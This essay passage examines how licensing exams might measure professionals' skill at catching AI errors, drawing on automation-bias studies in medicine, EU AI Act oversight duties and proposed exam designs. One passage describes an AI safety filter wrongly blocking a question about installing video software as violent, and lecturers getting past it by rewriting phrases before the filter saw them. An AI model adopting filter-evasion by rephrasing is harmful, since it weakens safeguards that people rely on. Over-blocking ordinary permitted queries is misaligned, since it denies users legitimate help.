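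Nobody knows how often to run such tests. In the Polish study, skill may have declined within three months, while AccComp discovered its problem after seven years, mainly because nobody had looked earlier. A board could start by testing a small group frequently, then test less often if their scores did not fall.

### How airlines keep pilots in practice

Airline pilots faced this problem long before language models. They flew by hand less often as autopilots improved, and some investigators have blamed the loss of manual skill for crashes in which the automation failed and the crew could not take over. The Polish researchers cite a study of airline pilots as evidence of the same effect they found in doctors.

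The industry responded with practice and testing. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable. Airline pilots also have to pass checks, commonly every six or twelve months and usually in a simulator, where an examiner can simulate an engine failure or switch off the autopilot. A pilot whose skills have declined is therefore likely to find out in the simulator before needing them in flight.

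Aviation's approach to manual skill is harder for other professions to copy, for two reasons. A pilot has to take over within seconds when the autopilot disconnects, so the need for manual skill is obvious. A lawyer whose AI stops working can usually wait or ask a colleague, and she needs unaided skill mainly to judge whether the AI's work is right. Aviation also has realistic simulators and a short list of manoeuvres that every pilot must be able to perform, while two lawyers at the same firm may do entirely different work.

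Professionals could practise working without AI, as pilots practise flying by hand. For example, once a year an accountant could work out one client's tax depreciation without software and then compare her figures with the software's. She would keep the skill, and if the figures differed, she would know that either she or the software had made a mistake.

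## Who catches an AI's mistakes

An accountant who works out one client's tax depreciation by hand each year must still decide whether to believe the software's figures for all the others. Most defences of AI-free exams depend on the assumption that she will decide well if she has the unaided skill. Researchers have tested this assumption on doctors by showing them AI output with mistakes, often planted, and counting how many they correct.

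### Experience and wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a well-known 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

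In a smaller experiment from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly when AI was right | Mammograms rated correctly when AI was wrong | Falsely marked brain scans rated clear, without AI | The same scans rated clear, with AI |
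|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, more than half of the very experienced radiologists' ratings were wrong too. Dratsch told Imaging Technology News (2023) that this had surprised the researchers. When the AI was right, the three groups performed almost equally well, so an examiner who saw only those mammograms could not have told who would catch an error.

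The brain scans are a bigger problem for defenders of AI-free exams. All three groups did equally well on them without AI, but with AI the inexperienced readers followed the false findings far more often than the very experienced ones. Their unaided results on the same scans did not predict this difference. With only 30 readings in each group, though, this is weak evidence.

Neither experiment shows how often AI misleads radiologists at work. In the main set, Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a product in clinical use would have, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

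Showing readers which parts of an image influenced the AI may help them catch its mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which heatmaps highlighting these parts cut biased decisions among junior readers from 41.7% to 20.0% of the manipulated cases. The most experienced readers still went wrong on about one in six of these cases with the heatmaps.

### Cancers that readers had found before

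Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers in England's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone, then the same 60 with a commercial AI system six weeks later. The researchers chose the set so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

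The readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers the AI missed. They had the skill to find most of these cancers, since they had done so six weeks earlier.

The eye-tracking results explain only part of the fall in sensitivity. Readers fixed their eyes on points in these images 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a drop of about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and been reassured because the AI had not marked it.

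Another possible explanation is that readers became less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which for all of them was the one with AI. That would have made them miss more cancers and also clear more healthy women. With AI, they did correctly clear more of the mammograms on which it had raised a false alarm (39%, up from 21%).

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that lead researcher Chen and her colleagues conclude that suppliers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a false alarm. A missed cancer is harder to catch because the AI has marked nothing for the reader to question.

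Experienced radiologists can still do better with AI overall even though its errors sometimes mislead them, because at normal error rates it helps them find more cancers than it leads them to miss. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual two readers, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common.

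### Doctors who had trained in AI

Some examiners and employers hope that people will catch more errors if they learn how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

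Doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The 73.3% average includes the three cases with sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the unadjusted gap in those cases was about 23 points. ChatGPT was optional, and only about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

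The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show that AI training doesn't work, although people often read it that way. It shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent the harm, and the doctors might have done even worse without it. Another trial from Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also trained all 60 participants, so it can't isolate the effect of training either.

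Warnings on individual cases have better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of verdicts from three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those without the warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

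This suggests that many of the doctors could correct an error once prompted to look for it, but it doesn't show that they would do so unprompted. The light will probably stay green if all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

### Mistakes that nobody planted

Two studies followed doctors dealing with errors the AI had made by itself. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2024, where a language model commented on clinicians' notes. Reviewers examined 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Sixty-seven of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases, however, the final notes fully removed a risk in the clinician's first version. Clinicians left 62% of the notes unchanged, although the model's advice nearly always followed local guidelines, so they seem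 to have ignored a good deal of sound advice.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial from 2026, is more encouraging. General cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical AI system. They usually identified these, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% excludes any fabrications the cardiologists didn't notice, because it comes from their own reports.

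### What doctors knew before they saw the answer

To test whether unaided skill predicts error-catching skill, researchers need to know what each person would have answered alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system built on the Llama 4 model, along with the medical texts it cited, and could change their own answer. CORA gave wrong answers in one-eighth of the decisions. The researchers had not planted these errors, and nobody had told the doctors to expect them.

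Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. We can use the study's counts to break down the 736 decisions by who was right at the start.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right alone | 467 of 473 finally right | 31 of 48 finally right |
| Doctor wrong alone | 110 of 171 finally right | 0 of 44 finally right |

In 44 decisions, the doctor and CORA both started out wrong, and the doctor never arrived at the right answer. This supports the case for AI-free exams, because doctors who did not already know the answer did not catch CORA's error. But even doctors who had the right answer gave it up in 17 of 48 decisions when CORA disagreed.

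CORA's errors were also more common on questions that doctors found hard. Doctors working alone correctly answered 73% of the questions CORA got right and 52% of those it got wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on how the errors of clinicians and language models overlap, offers one possible reason: models learn from medical text written by people, and may pick up the habits of thought that mislead doctors.

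A score on an unaided exam can overstate how well a doctor catches an AI's mistakes. The doctors in this study knew the answers to 71% of all the questions but only 52% of those CORA got wrong, and they corrected 34% of CORA's errors.

Doctors whose first answer was right kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought that no citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The study can't prove that the citations caused this, since a doctor who already doubted her answer may have read them more generously. Still, lawyers and doctors are often told to prefer AI tools that cite sources, and a source on the right subject can make a wrong answer more convincing.

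Because each doctor faced only about two of CORA's errors, the study can't show whether the doctors who did best alone were also the best at catching errors. Testing that would require giving each professional dozens of AI errors to catch, as well as an unaided exam. The study may also overstate how well doctors catch errors at work, because it made them commit to an answer before seeing CORA's, and at work many people read the AI's answer first.

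### Why errors get through, and what an exam could detect

A professional may miss an AI's error because she lacks the knowledge to recognise it, doesn't look, has no time to check, or trusts a confident answer over her own judgement. Exams can detect some of these causes much better than others.

AI-free exams already test for lack of knowledge, and the 44 decisions that both the doctor and CORA got wrong show that this is worth doing. These exams would be even more useful if they gave extra weight to the kinds of question that AI tends to get wrong.

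A failure to look is much harder to detect in an exam, because candidates know that every answer counts. But the NHS readers missed cancers they had found before, even though they were in a study that tracked their eyes with cameras. Some inattention therefore persists when people know they are being watched, and an exam that gave candidates AI output might expose it.

Checking an AI's work takes time, and examiners can set a time limit. The NHS readers spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms without AI marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. An exam could show whether a candidate spends limited time on the riskiest items, but not whether her employer will give her enough time. Shortage of time doesn't explain every missed mistake, since the doctors in the Qazi trial had more than 12 minutes for each case.

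Of the reasons people fail to catch an AI's mistakes, deference to the AI is the one a test of knowledge is most likely to miss. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes an experiment in which trainee doctors rated breast images and recommended what to do next, sometimes after an AI gave them a wrong estimate of the cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly, they changed their recommendation to fit the wrong estimate. They gave a wrong rating but the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations. An examiner who marked only the ratings would have given full credit to trainees who then recommended the wrong care.

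Examiners can detect deference by recording a candidate's answer before and after she sees the AI's, as Chanda and colleagues did. In an earlier experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it did about as much harm either way. An oral examiner could therefore learn something about deference without using AI, by confidently proposing a wrong diagnosis herself.

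All these experiments involved doctors. How far the results apply to lawyers, auditors and engineers probably depends on how easily a person can check the AI's answer. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Sánchez suggests this could explain why doctors gain more from AI that marks a spot on an image, which they can inspect, than from AI that proposes a diagnosis, which they can check only by working through the case again.

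A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, and an engineer can recalculate the moment in a beam almost as quickly. If somebody checks, a false citation or a miscalculated moment should be easier to catch than the errors in the Qazi trial. A memo that misreads a real case, or a design that starts from the wrong load, should be harder to catch, like a wrong diagnosis. In the South African accountancy exam, most candidates noticed that ChatGPT had suggested a debt ratio for a company without debt, but the examiners had told them to criticise its suggestions.

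### When the AI is better than the professional

Correcting AI more often may be a mistake. If an AI is right more often than the person checking it, many of the checker's changes will make its work worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites studies in which AI systems did better than doctors at diagnosis, choosing tests and recommending treatment.

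*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence for this objection. The researchers gave 50 doctors complex written cases to work through using their usual references, and randomly assigned them to work with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts, clung to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap between the AI alone and doctors using it could well be wider now.

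The dermatology study shows how such a gap arises. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors who used it were right in 608. They corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors but answered wrongly in 67 of the 644 decisions that it got right. In 61 of those 67, they had started with a wrong answer and kept it. If the doctors had always copied CORA, they would have got 36 more decisions right.

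Wrong overrides, where a professional rejects an AI's correct answer, have to be counted along with caught errors, because they can hurt a patient or client just as a missed error can. The doctors corrected a third of CORA's mistakes, which sounds like a useful safeguard, but that figure leaves out their wrong overrides.

Changing correct answers to wrong ones also matters more as AI improves. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and a professional corrects a third of the 50 errors, or about 17. She does more good than harm only if she changes fewer than 17 of the 950 correct answers, or 1.8%, to wrong ones. The dermatologists' rate was 10%. If the AI were right 99% of the time and she still corrected a third of its errors, the limit would fall to about one correct answer in 300.

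Human review may be worthwhile even when it adds more errors than it catches, because an AI's worst errors may be much more dangerous than the ones people introduce. In the dermatology study, review would have been worthwhile if each error the doctors caught was more than about twice as harmful as each one they added, but no one measured how harmful the errors were.

Written cases also favour the AI, because somebody has already examined the patient and selected the facts. At work, a doctor has to notice that the patient is confused, and an engineer has to learn that the office will become a library, before a model can use the information. The cardiology trial showed that doctors with AI made fewer errors overall, but it did not test AMIE alone, so it does not show whether the cardiologists improved on the system's own answers.

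People may also be able to learn when to override an AI. When most of the dermatologists who rated a question thought that a citation supported CORA's answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Their doubts therefore helped identify wrong answers, although CORA was still right more often than not when they had them.

I don't think this objection means professionals should stop checking, but it does change what a good checker looks like. When the AI is accurate, a good checker changes few answers and has a specific reason for each change, such as a fact the AI did not have or a source that doesn't support the AI's claim.

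### What EU law asks of overseers

European Union law covers the competence of people who oversee AI. The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including most AI-enabled medical devices. A research tool used by a lawyer to prepare a client's case would usually fall outside this class.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to provide the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limitations, detect when it isn't working properly, and stay aware of automation bias.

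These duties do not apply yet. The Act set dates in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

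The same regulation weakened a broader duty. Organisations once had to ensure that staff who work with AI were sufficiently literate in it, but now only have to take measures to help them develop that literacy.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets an exam, a pass mark or a minimum number of training hours, and Article 26 lets organisations decide how to use their own resources for oversight. A hospital could appoint a radiologist to oversee an AI system because she holds a licence and has attended a course on AI. The Qazi trial gives some reason to doubt that these qualifications are enough, since its participants had both.

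Making overseers aware of automation bias may not achieve much either. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this duty will be hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. A hospital could get better evidence by giving its radiologists a mix of old scans that its own AI had read correctly and incorrectly, and counting both the errors they caught and the correct findings they rejected.

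## How an exam could test candidates who have AI available

A hospital that tested its radiologists on old scans, some of which its AI had misread, would be running a small exam with AI in it. Kaplan wants something similar for whole professions. In September 2026 it proposed exams in two stages. Candidates would first show their baseline knowledge without AI, and would then do realistic work with AI available. The second stage would score four skills:

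- critical evaluation, which means spotting inventions and errors in AI output;
- justified deviation, which means challenging an AI's recommendation and defending the decision to depart from it;
- prompt calibration, which means directing the AI and refining its output instead of accepting the first draft;
- metacognitive awareness, which means recognising when to rely on the AI and when to step in.

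Kaplan sells exams, so it has a commercial interest in adding a second stage. Its proposal contains no sample question, and Kaplan acknowledges that most of the design work remains to be done. It says each skill must correspond to something an examiner can observe, which is much easier for some of the four skills than for others.

Critical evaluation is the easiest to test. The examiner shows candidates AI output with known errors and counts the ones they correct. To test justified deviation, the examiner also needs to include correct recommendations, or candidates will learn to always disagree. Candidates also need to give reasons, because they can reject a wrong answer by luck. *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* describes an exercise in which 148 students judged whether GPT-3.5 had answered exam questions correctly. On the median question, 61% judged correctly,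 not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and only 56% did so with an accurate reason.

Marking thousands of written reasons takes time. The National Board of Medical Examiners is studying whether AI could score free-text answers (*AI in Assessment*, 2026). However, Kaplan notes that the EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning as high-risk.

Prompt calibration is probably the weakest of the four. Riedl and Weidmann had people rate how well users' prompts took account of what the AI knew, and a single rater's reliability was only 0.13, where 1 would be perfect. The skill may also become outdated quickly. *Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants* tested models on medical school exams with and without carefully written prompts. Better prompts raised GPT-3.5's score by 8 to 13 percentage points on three of four sets of questions, but changed GPT-4o's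 by less than three points on all four. That finding may not apply to professional work, because an exam question already contains the facts the model needs and a lawyer's first message about a messy case may not.

To test metacognitive awareness, an examiner could give candidates 40 questions and let them consult the AI on only ten. Candidates who know where they are weak would consult it on the questions they were most likely to get wrong. Testing this skill or prompt calibration requires a live model, while the first two skills can be tested with AI output prepared in advance.

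### Where examiners have let AI in

No licensing body in medicine, law, accountancy or engineering appears to have given candidates a working AI tool in a live exam, although SAICA has given them ChatGPT's output to criticise. The nearest examples come from computing. TCM Security's *AI Tools and Certification Exams* lets candidates for its IT security certificates use their own AI tools if they disclose in their report where, why and how they used them. The *Using AI in Assessments Policy* of BCS, the British professional body for IT, bans AI in exams that test a learner's own knowledge but allows some uses in projects, such as apprentices' use of tools from their jobs. This resembles Kaplan's division, except that the second part is coursework.

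The UK actuaries' body, the IFoA, expects generative AI to support future assessments in which candidates show professional competence without memorising and repeating content. It does not say that candidates would have AI available during the exam.

The most useful pilot took place at Trinity College Dublin, in a master's course on film and video engineering. In *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering*, O'Regan and Kokaram (2026) describe an assistant they built on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. It searched the course's slides and lecture transcripts and answered with citations. They instructed it to guide students step by step instead of just stating the answer.

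The 43 students sat three supervised open-book exams in spring 2025, and could use the assistant only in the second. They sent it 564 queries during that exam, about 13 per active session. The lecturers had written the second exam to emphasise thinking that the assistant couldn't do for the students. Average marks on the three exams were 53.5%, 52.5% and 52.3%, and did not differ significantly.

O'Regan and Kokaram conclude that AI need not compromise an exam's validity if the questions are suited to AI use. The average marks are encouraging but give limited support to that conclusion, because each exam had different questions. Lecturers can bring the average back to its earlier level by writing harder questions for the exam with AI, regardless of what the exam then measures. It would be better to check whether the same students came top with and without AI, and whether each question still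 separated strong students from weak ones, as the American Board of Internal Medicine did when it tried out UpToDate.

Medical educators have proposed practical exams in which students move between short tasks at separate stations. *Preparing the AI-Ready Dentist* suggests a station that shows photographs of a patient's mouth beside an AI's list of possible diagnoses, including early cancer. *A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes stations such as one in which an AI's misdiagnosis has led to a dispute with a patient, and a scale for marking how students handle conflicts between doctor and AI. The experts gave the most weight to the principle that the doctor leads and the AI assists, and somewhat less to identifying the AI's errors, so the exam would also need stations where the AI is right.

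Law schools, by contrast, are mostly keeping AI out of exams. LegalTech Monitor's *In Banning AI, Is Berkeley Law Shortchanging Its Students* (2026) reports that Berkeley banned AI in all exams from that summer. Stanford Law School's *Use of Generative AI Technology* bans it unless the instructor agrees in writing beforehand. Poh's *Strengthening Foundational Skills in the AI Era* (2026) reports that two law schools in Singapore are replacing open-book exams with exams that are closed-book or allow only specified materials. A professor at one of them compares this to teaching children arithmetic even though every phone has a calculator. Some disagree, including a law professor who argues in Slaw's *Should Law Students Be Using AI Even on Exams* (2025) that it may be time to stop treating AI use as cheating.

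### Why a realistic exam would measure very little

Suppose an exam shows candidates an AI's answer to each question and lets them keep or change it. The AI is right with probability a. A candidate corrects a share h of its errors and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct answers. Her expected score is

S = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h.

The first term is the correct answers she leaves alone, and the second is the errors she puts right.

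If the AI is right 95% of the time, a candidate who accepts every answer scores 95%. A careful checker who corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct answers scores 96.1%. On a 200-question exam, that 1.1-point gap is about two questions, and chance typically moves a single score by roughly 1.5 points (its standard error). If exactly ten of the AI's answers are wrong, there is about a one in four chance that the checker will score no higher than the candidate who accepts everything. The exam would need about 1,600 questions for the gap to be twice its standard error.

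Examiners can get a much larger gap between candidates' scores by planting errors, as researchers have done in experiments with doctors. If half of the AI's answers are wrong, the candidate who accepts everything scores 50% and the careful checker scores 79%. But planting errors changes which candidate scores highest. The table includes a suspicious candidate, who corrects 90% of the errors but spoils 30% of the correct answers.

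| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Accepts everything | Careful checker | Suspicious candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 96.1% | 71.0% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 90.4% | 74.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 79.0% | 80.0% |

With errors in half of the answers, the suspicious candidate comes first. At the realistic error rate, she comes last by 24 points.

Examiners could use each candidate's h and f to calculate what she would score at the realistic error rate. The suspicious candidate would then be last again, but the gap between the other two would shrink back to 1.1 points, which is less than the standard error.

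Two separate pass marks would work better. Candidates might have to correct at least half of the errors and change no more than 5% of the correct answers. On an exam with 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, the careful checker would pass both parts about 97% of the time. The candidate who accepts everything would fail the first part, and the suspicious one would almost certainly fail the second. At three minutes an answer, this exam would take ten hours, so most examiners would have to use fewer answers and accept less precision.

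The planted errors should be ones that AI models really make, and these don't always make the whole answer wrong. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on an orthopaedics exam, but that a third of its references were invented or misrepresented, even in otherwise sound answers. A candidate who rejected such an answer because of its reference would have noticed a real fault and still harmed the patient. The examiner would need to let her keep the diagnosis and strike out the reference.

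### Candidates who expect errors

Candidates check an AI's answers more carefully in any exam than they would at work, and planting errors in those answers widens the difference. If half of the answers are wrong, candidates soon learn to check everything, though they might check very little at work after weeks without noticing a mistake.

A mark from an exam in which the AI is wrong 50% of the time may be a poor guide to how a candidate performs when it is wrong 5% of the time. Some evidence comes from Riedl and Weidmann's analysis of an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice with explanations and could not reply to it. On some tasks, people differed nearly as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. A person's accuracy with AI therefore depends on how far they trust it as well as on their skill, and Riedl and Weidmann expect that accuracy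 to change with the AI's error rate.

One remedy is to keep the error rate secret. Candidates would still estimate it from past papers and from the first few questions, so examiners would have to vary it. Some sections could contain no errors, which would penalise anyone who changed answers just because they expected mistakes. A section could also open with a run of correct answers, as the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did.

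Another option is to hide a few errors in a long task that isn't obviously about checking. An accountant might get an AI-prepared file with 300 figures, three of them wrong, and have to write to the client about the company's tax position. This is closer to real work, and it can expose a candidate who trusts the file without checking it. But it takes several hours to test a candidate on three errors, and the result depends too much on luck to decide one person's licence. Someone who normally catches 60% of errors would miss all three about 6% of the time, and someone who normally catches 20% would catch at least two about 10% of the time.

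Long tasks could still help check the shorter ones. If a few thousand candidates did both, examiners could see whether people who correct many planted errors in the short questions also find more of them in the long task's file. If they don't, the short questions are measuring something candidates do only in exams.

### Estimating two abilities at once

A two-stage exam gives each candidate two results, and examiners need to know whether the second adds anything to the first. Riedl and Weidmann's study shows how to find out. Participants typically answered three questions alone and nine with AI, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers assigned questions at random from a pool of 396, so on average about five people answered each question alone and 15 answered it with AI. This let the researchers estimate how hard each question was with and without AI.

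They used item response theory, as the UpToDate trial did, but gave each person two abilities: θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. The chance of a correct answer with AI is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(κ − β − γ))),

where β is the question's difficulty for people working alone and γ is the amount by which that difficulty changes when AI is available. For someone working alone, θ replaces κ and γ drops out. Someone with θ = 0 has a 50% chance on a question with β = 0. If her κ is 1 and γ is 0, the chance rises to 73% with AI.

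People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right. GPT-4o alone got 71%, and the small version of Llama 3.1 got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16, after adjusting for question difficulty. In 2025, before revising their analysis, Riedl and Weidmann had estimated these gains at 29 and 23 points. A statistical model with two abilities predicted people's answers considerably better than a model with one.

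The overlap between the two abilities is less certain. The main estimate of their correlation was 0.34, but it was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose unaided ability the researchers could measure more precisely. A real licensing exam has hundreds of questions, so it might show a higher correlation than either estimate. If the correlation were 0.9, a second stage would hardly be worth adding.

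The study also shows why the second stage would need to be long. The variance in people's ability was 1.39 when they worked alone and 0.58 when they worked with AI, partly because the best had little room to improve. People whose abilities are close together are harder to rank, so, other things being equal, examiners would need about 2.4 times as many questions to rank candidates as reliably with AI as without it. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individual participants because three unaided questions reveal little about any one of them, but a licensing exam has to judge each candidate.

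Their results also bear on whether to give candidates a live model or prepared output. People who could talk to the AI improved even on questions that it couldn't answer alone. In the older experiment with one-way advice, people with AI did worse than people without it on every question that the AI got wrong. The experiments used different tasks and people, so the contrast may not be entirely due to conversation. But an exam that shows candidates a finished AI answer may well measure a different skill from one that lets them question the AI, and examiners should choose whichever is closer to how the work is done.

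Examiners could use the same method in a licensing exam by drawing the questions for both stages from one pool and varying which candidates answer which questions with AI. They would also need the AI's score on each question when it works alone, as would anyone repeating the UpToDate trial.

### Giving everyone the same tool

If candidates bring their own AI, those with the best subscriptions have an advantage. Giving everyone the same model mostly solves that problem but creates others, as Kaplan acknowledges by listing standardisation among the open questions.

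Models change between sittings of an exam. In *Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants*, GPT-3.5 scored 59% on a medical school midterm and OpenAI's later o1 model scored 94%, while the students averaged 89%. A candidate who copied the model's answers would fail or excel depending on the year. The choice of model affects scores less when candidates work with it instead of just copying. Riedl and Weidmann found that the 32-point gap between their two models shrank to about six points when people worked with them, but six points could still decide whether many candidates passed.

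Examiners could keep the same version of the model for several years, if the supplier agreed to keep it running, but it would soon be out of date. FSBPT's *Next-Gen Credentialing AI, Human Oversight, and Content Creation*, based on a talk by staff of medical and physical therapy examining bodies and two physical therapy educators, warns that tools that are state of the art early in the year may be outdated by the end of it. If examiners update the model instead, they have to reuse some questions from the earlier sitting to work out how much easier the new model has made the exam, then adjust the pass mark.

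The same model can also give two candidates different answers. ChatGPT changed its answer between attempts on a fifth of the USMLE questions that Yaneva and colleagues tried. If the model had an even chance of getting each of 40 questions right in a 200-question exam, the scores of candidates who copied every answer would vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. Today's models are probably more consistent on such questions, but a conversation gives their answers more chances to diverge. Giving every candidate the same prepared output avoids the problem. With a live model, the examiner could at least keep every transcript, so that a candidate who got an unusually bad reply could appeal.

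A supplied model can also fail in less predictable ways. The Trinity course teaches a video program called Nuke, and when someone asked how to install it, the safety filter blocked the question as violent. O'Regan and Kokaram fixed this by replacing certain phrases before the filter saw them. A medical exam would include many questions about overdoses, wounds and poisons, so the examiner would have to test the filter on all of them in advance.

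Candidates will also arrive with unequal practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people need to learn when to rely on AI and when to rely on themselves, and that practice and feedback can help. A trainee whose firm pays for a good legal AI gets that practice every day, while one at a small office may not. If practice makes her better at catching errors, she is more competent and that advantage is legitimate, but familiarity with the tool's interface isn't competence. Examiners could reduce the advantage from familiarity by giving every candidate free access to the exam's own tool for several months beforehand, along with practice tasks that show which errors they missed. SAICA lets its candidates use AI before the exam, but they have to find their own.

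### Tasks that newer models make trivial

A task that needs a person's judgement this year may not need it next year. Poh reports that from 2027 every core course at Singapore Management University's law school must include an "AI-resistant" activity in which students reason well beyond what AI alone can produce. Few first-year students could reason that far beyond a current model in a written essay. The school's plans for oral questioning and debates are more promising, but mainly because students will have no AI to help them. The models may also do well in oral exams. *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations* cites a study in which ChatGPT performed about as well as people in a standardised oral exam graded by examiners from the American Board of Anesthesiology.

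Examiners could try each question on the latest models before every sitting and drop the ones the models solve. After a few years, the exam might consist of odd puzzles that the models still failed, which would have little to do with the job. Questions that ask candidates to find planted errors stay usable for longer, since an examiner can always add a mistake to a good answer. But as real models stop making a certain kind of mistake, testing whether candidates can catch it becomes less useful.

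The tasks most likely to remain useful as AI improves are those in which the AI lacks a fact that the candidate can find out. Suppose an engineering candidate is given an AI's design for the second storey of an office building, then interviews an actor playing the client, who mentions in passing that this storey will hold the archive. Even if the design fits the brief perfectly, the candidate has to notice that the brief is now wrong, tell the AI or recalculate the loads herself, and explain the change. Examiners could vary the fact from one candidate to the next. For some candidates, the client would say nothing that affected the design, and the right decision would be to leave it unchanged.
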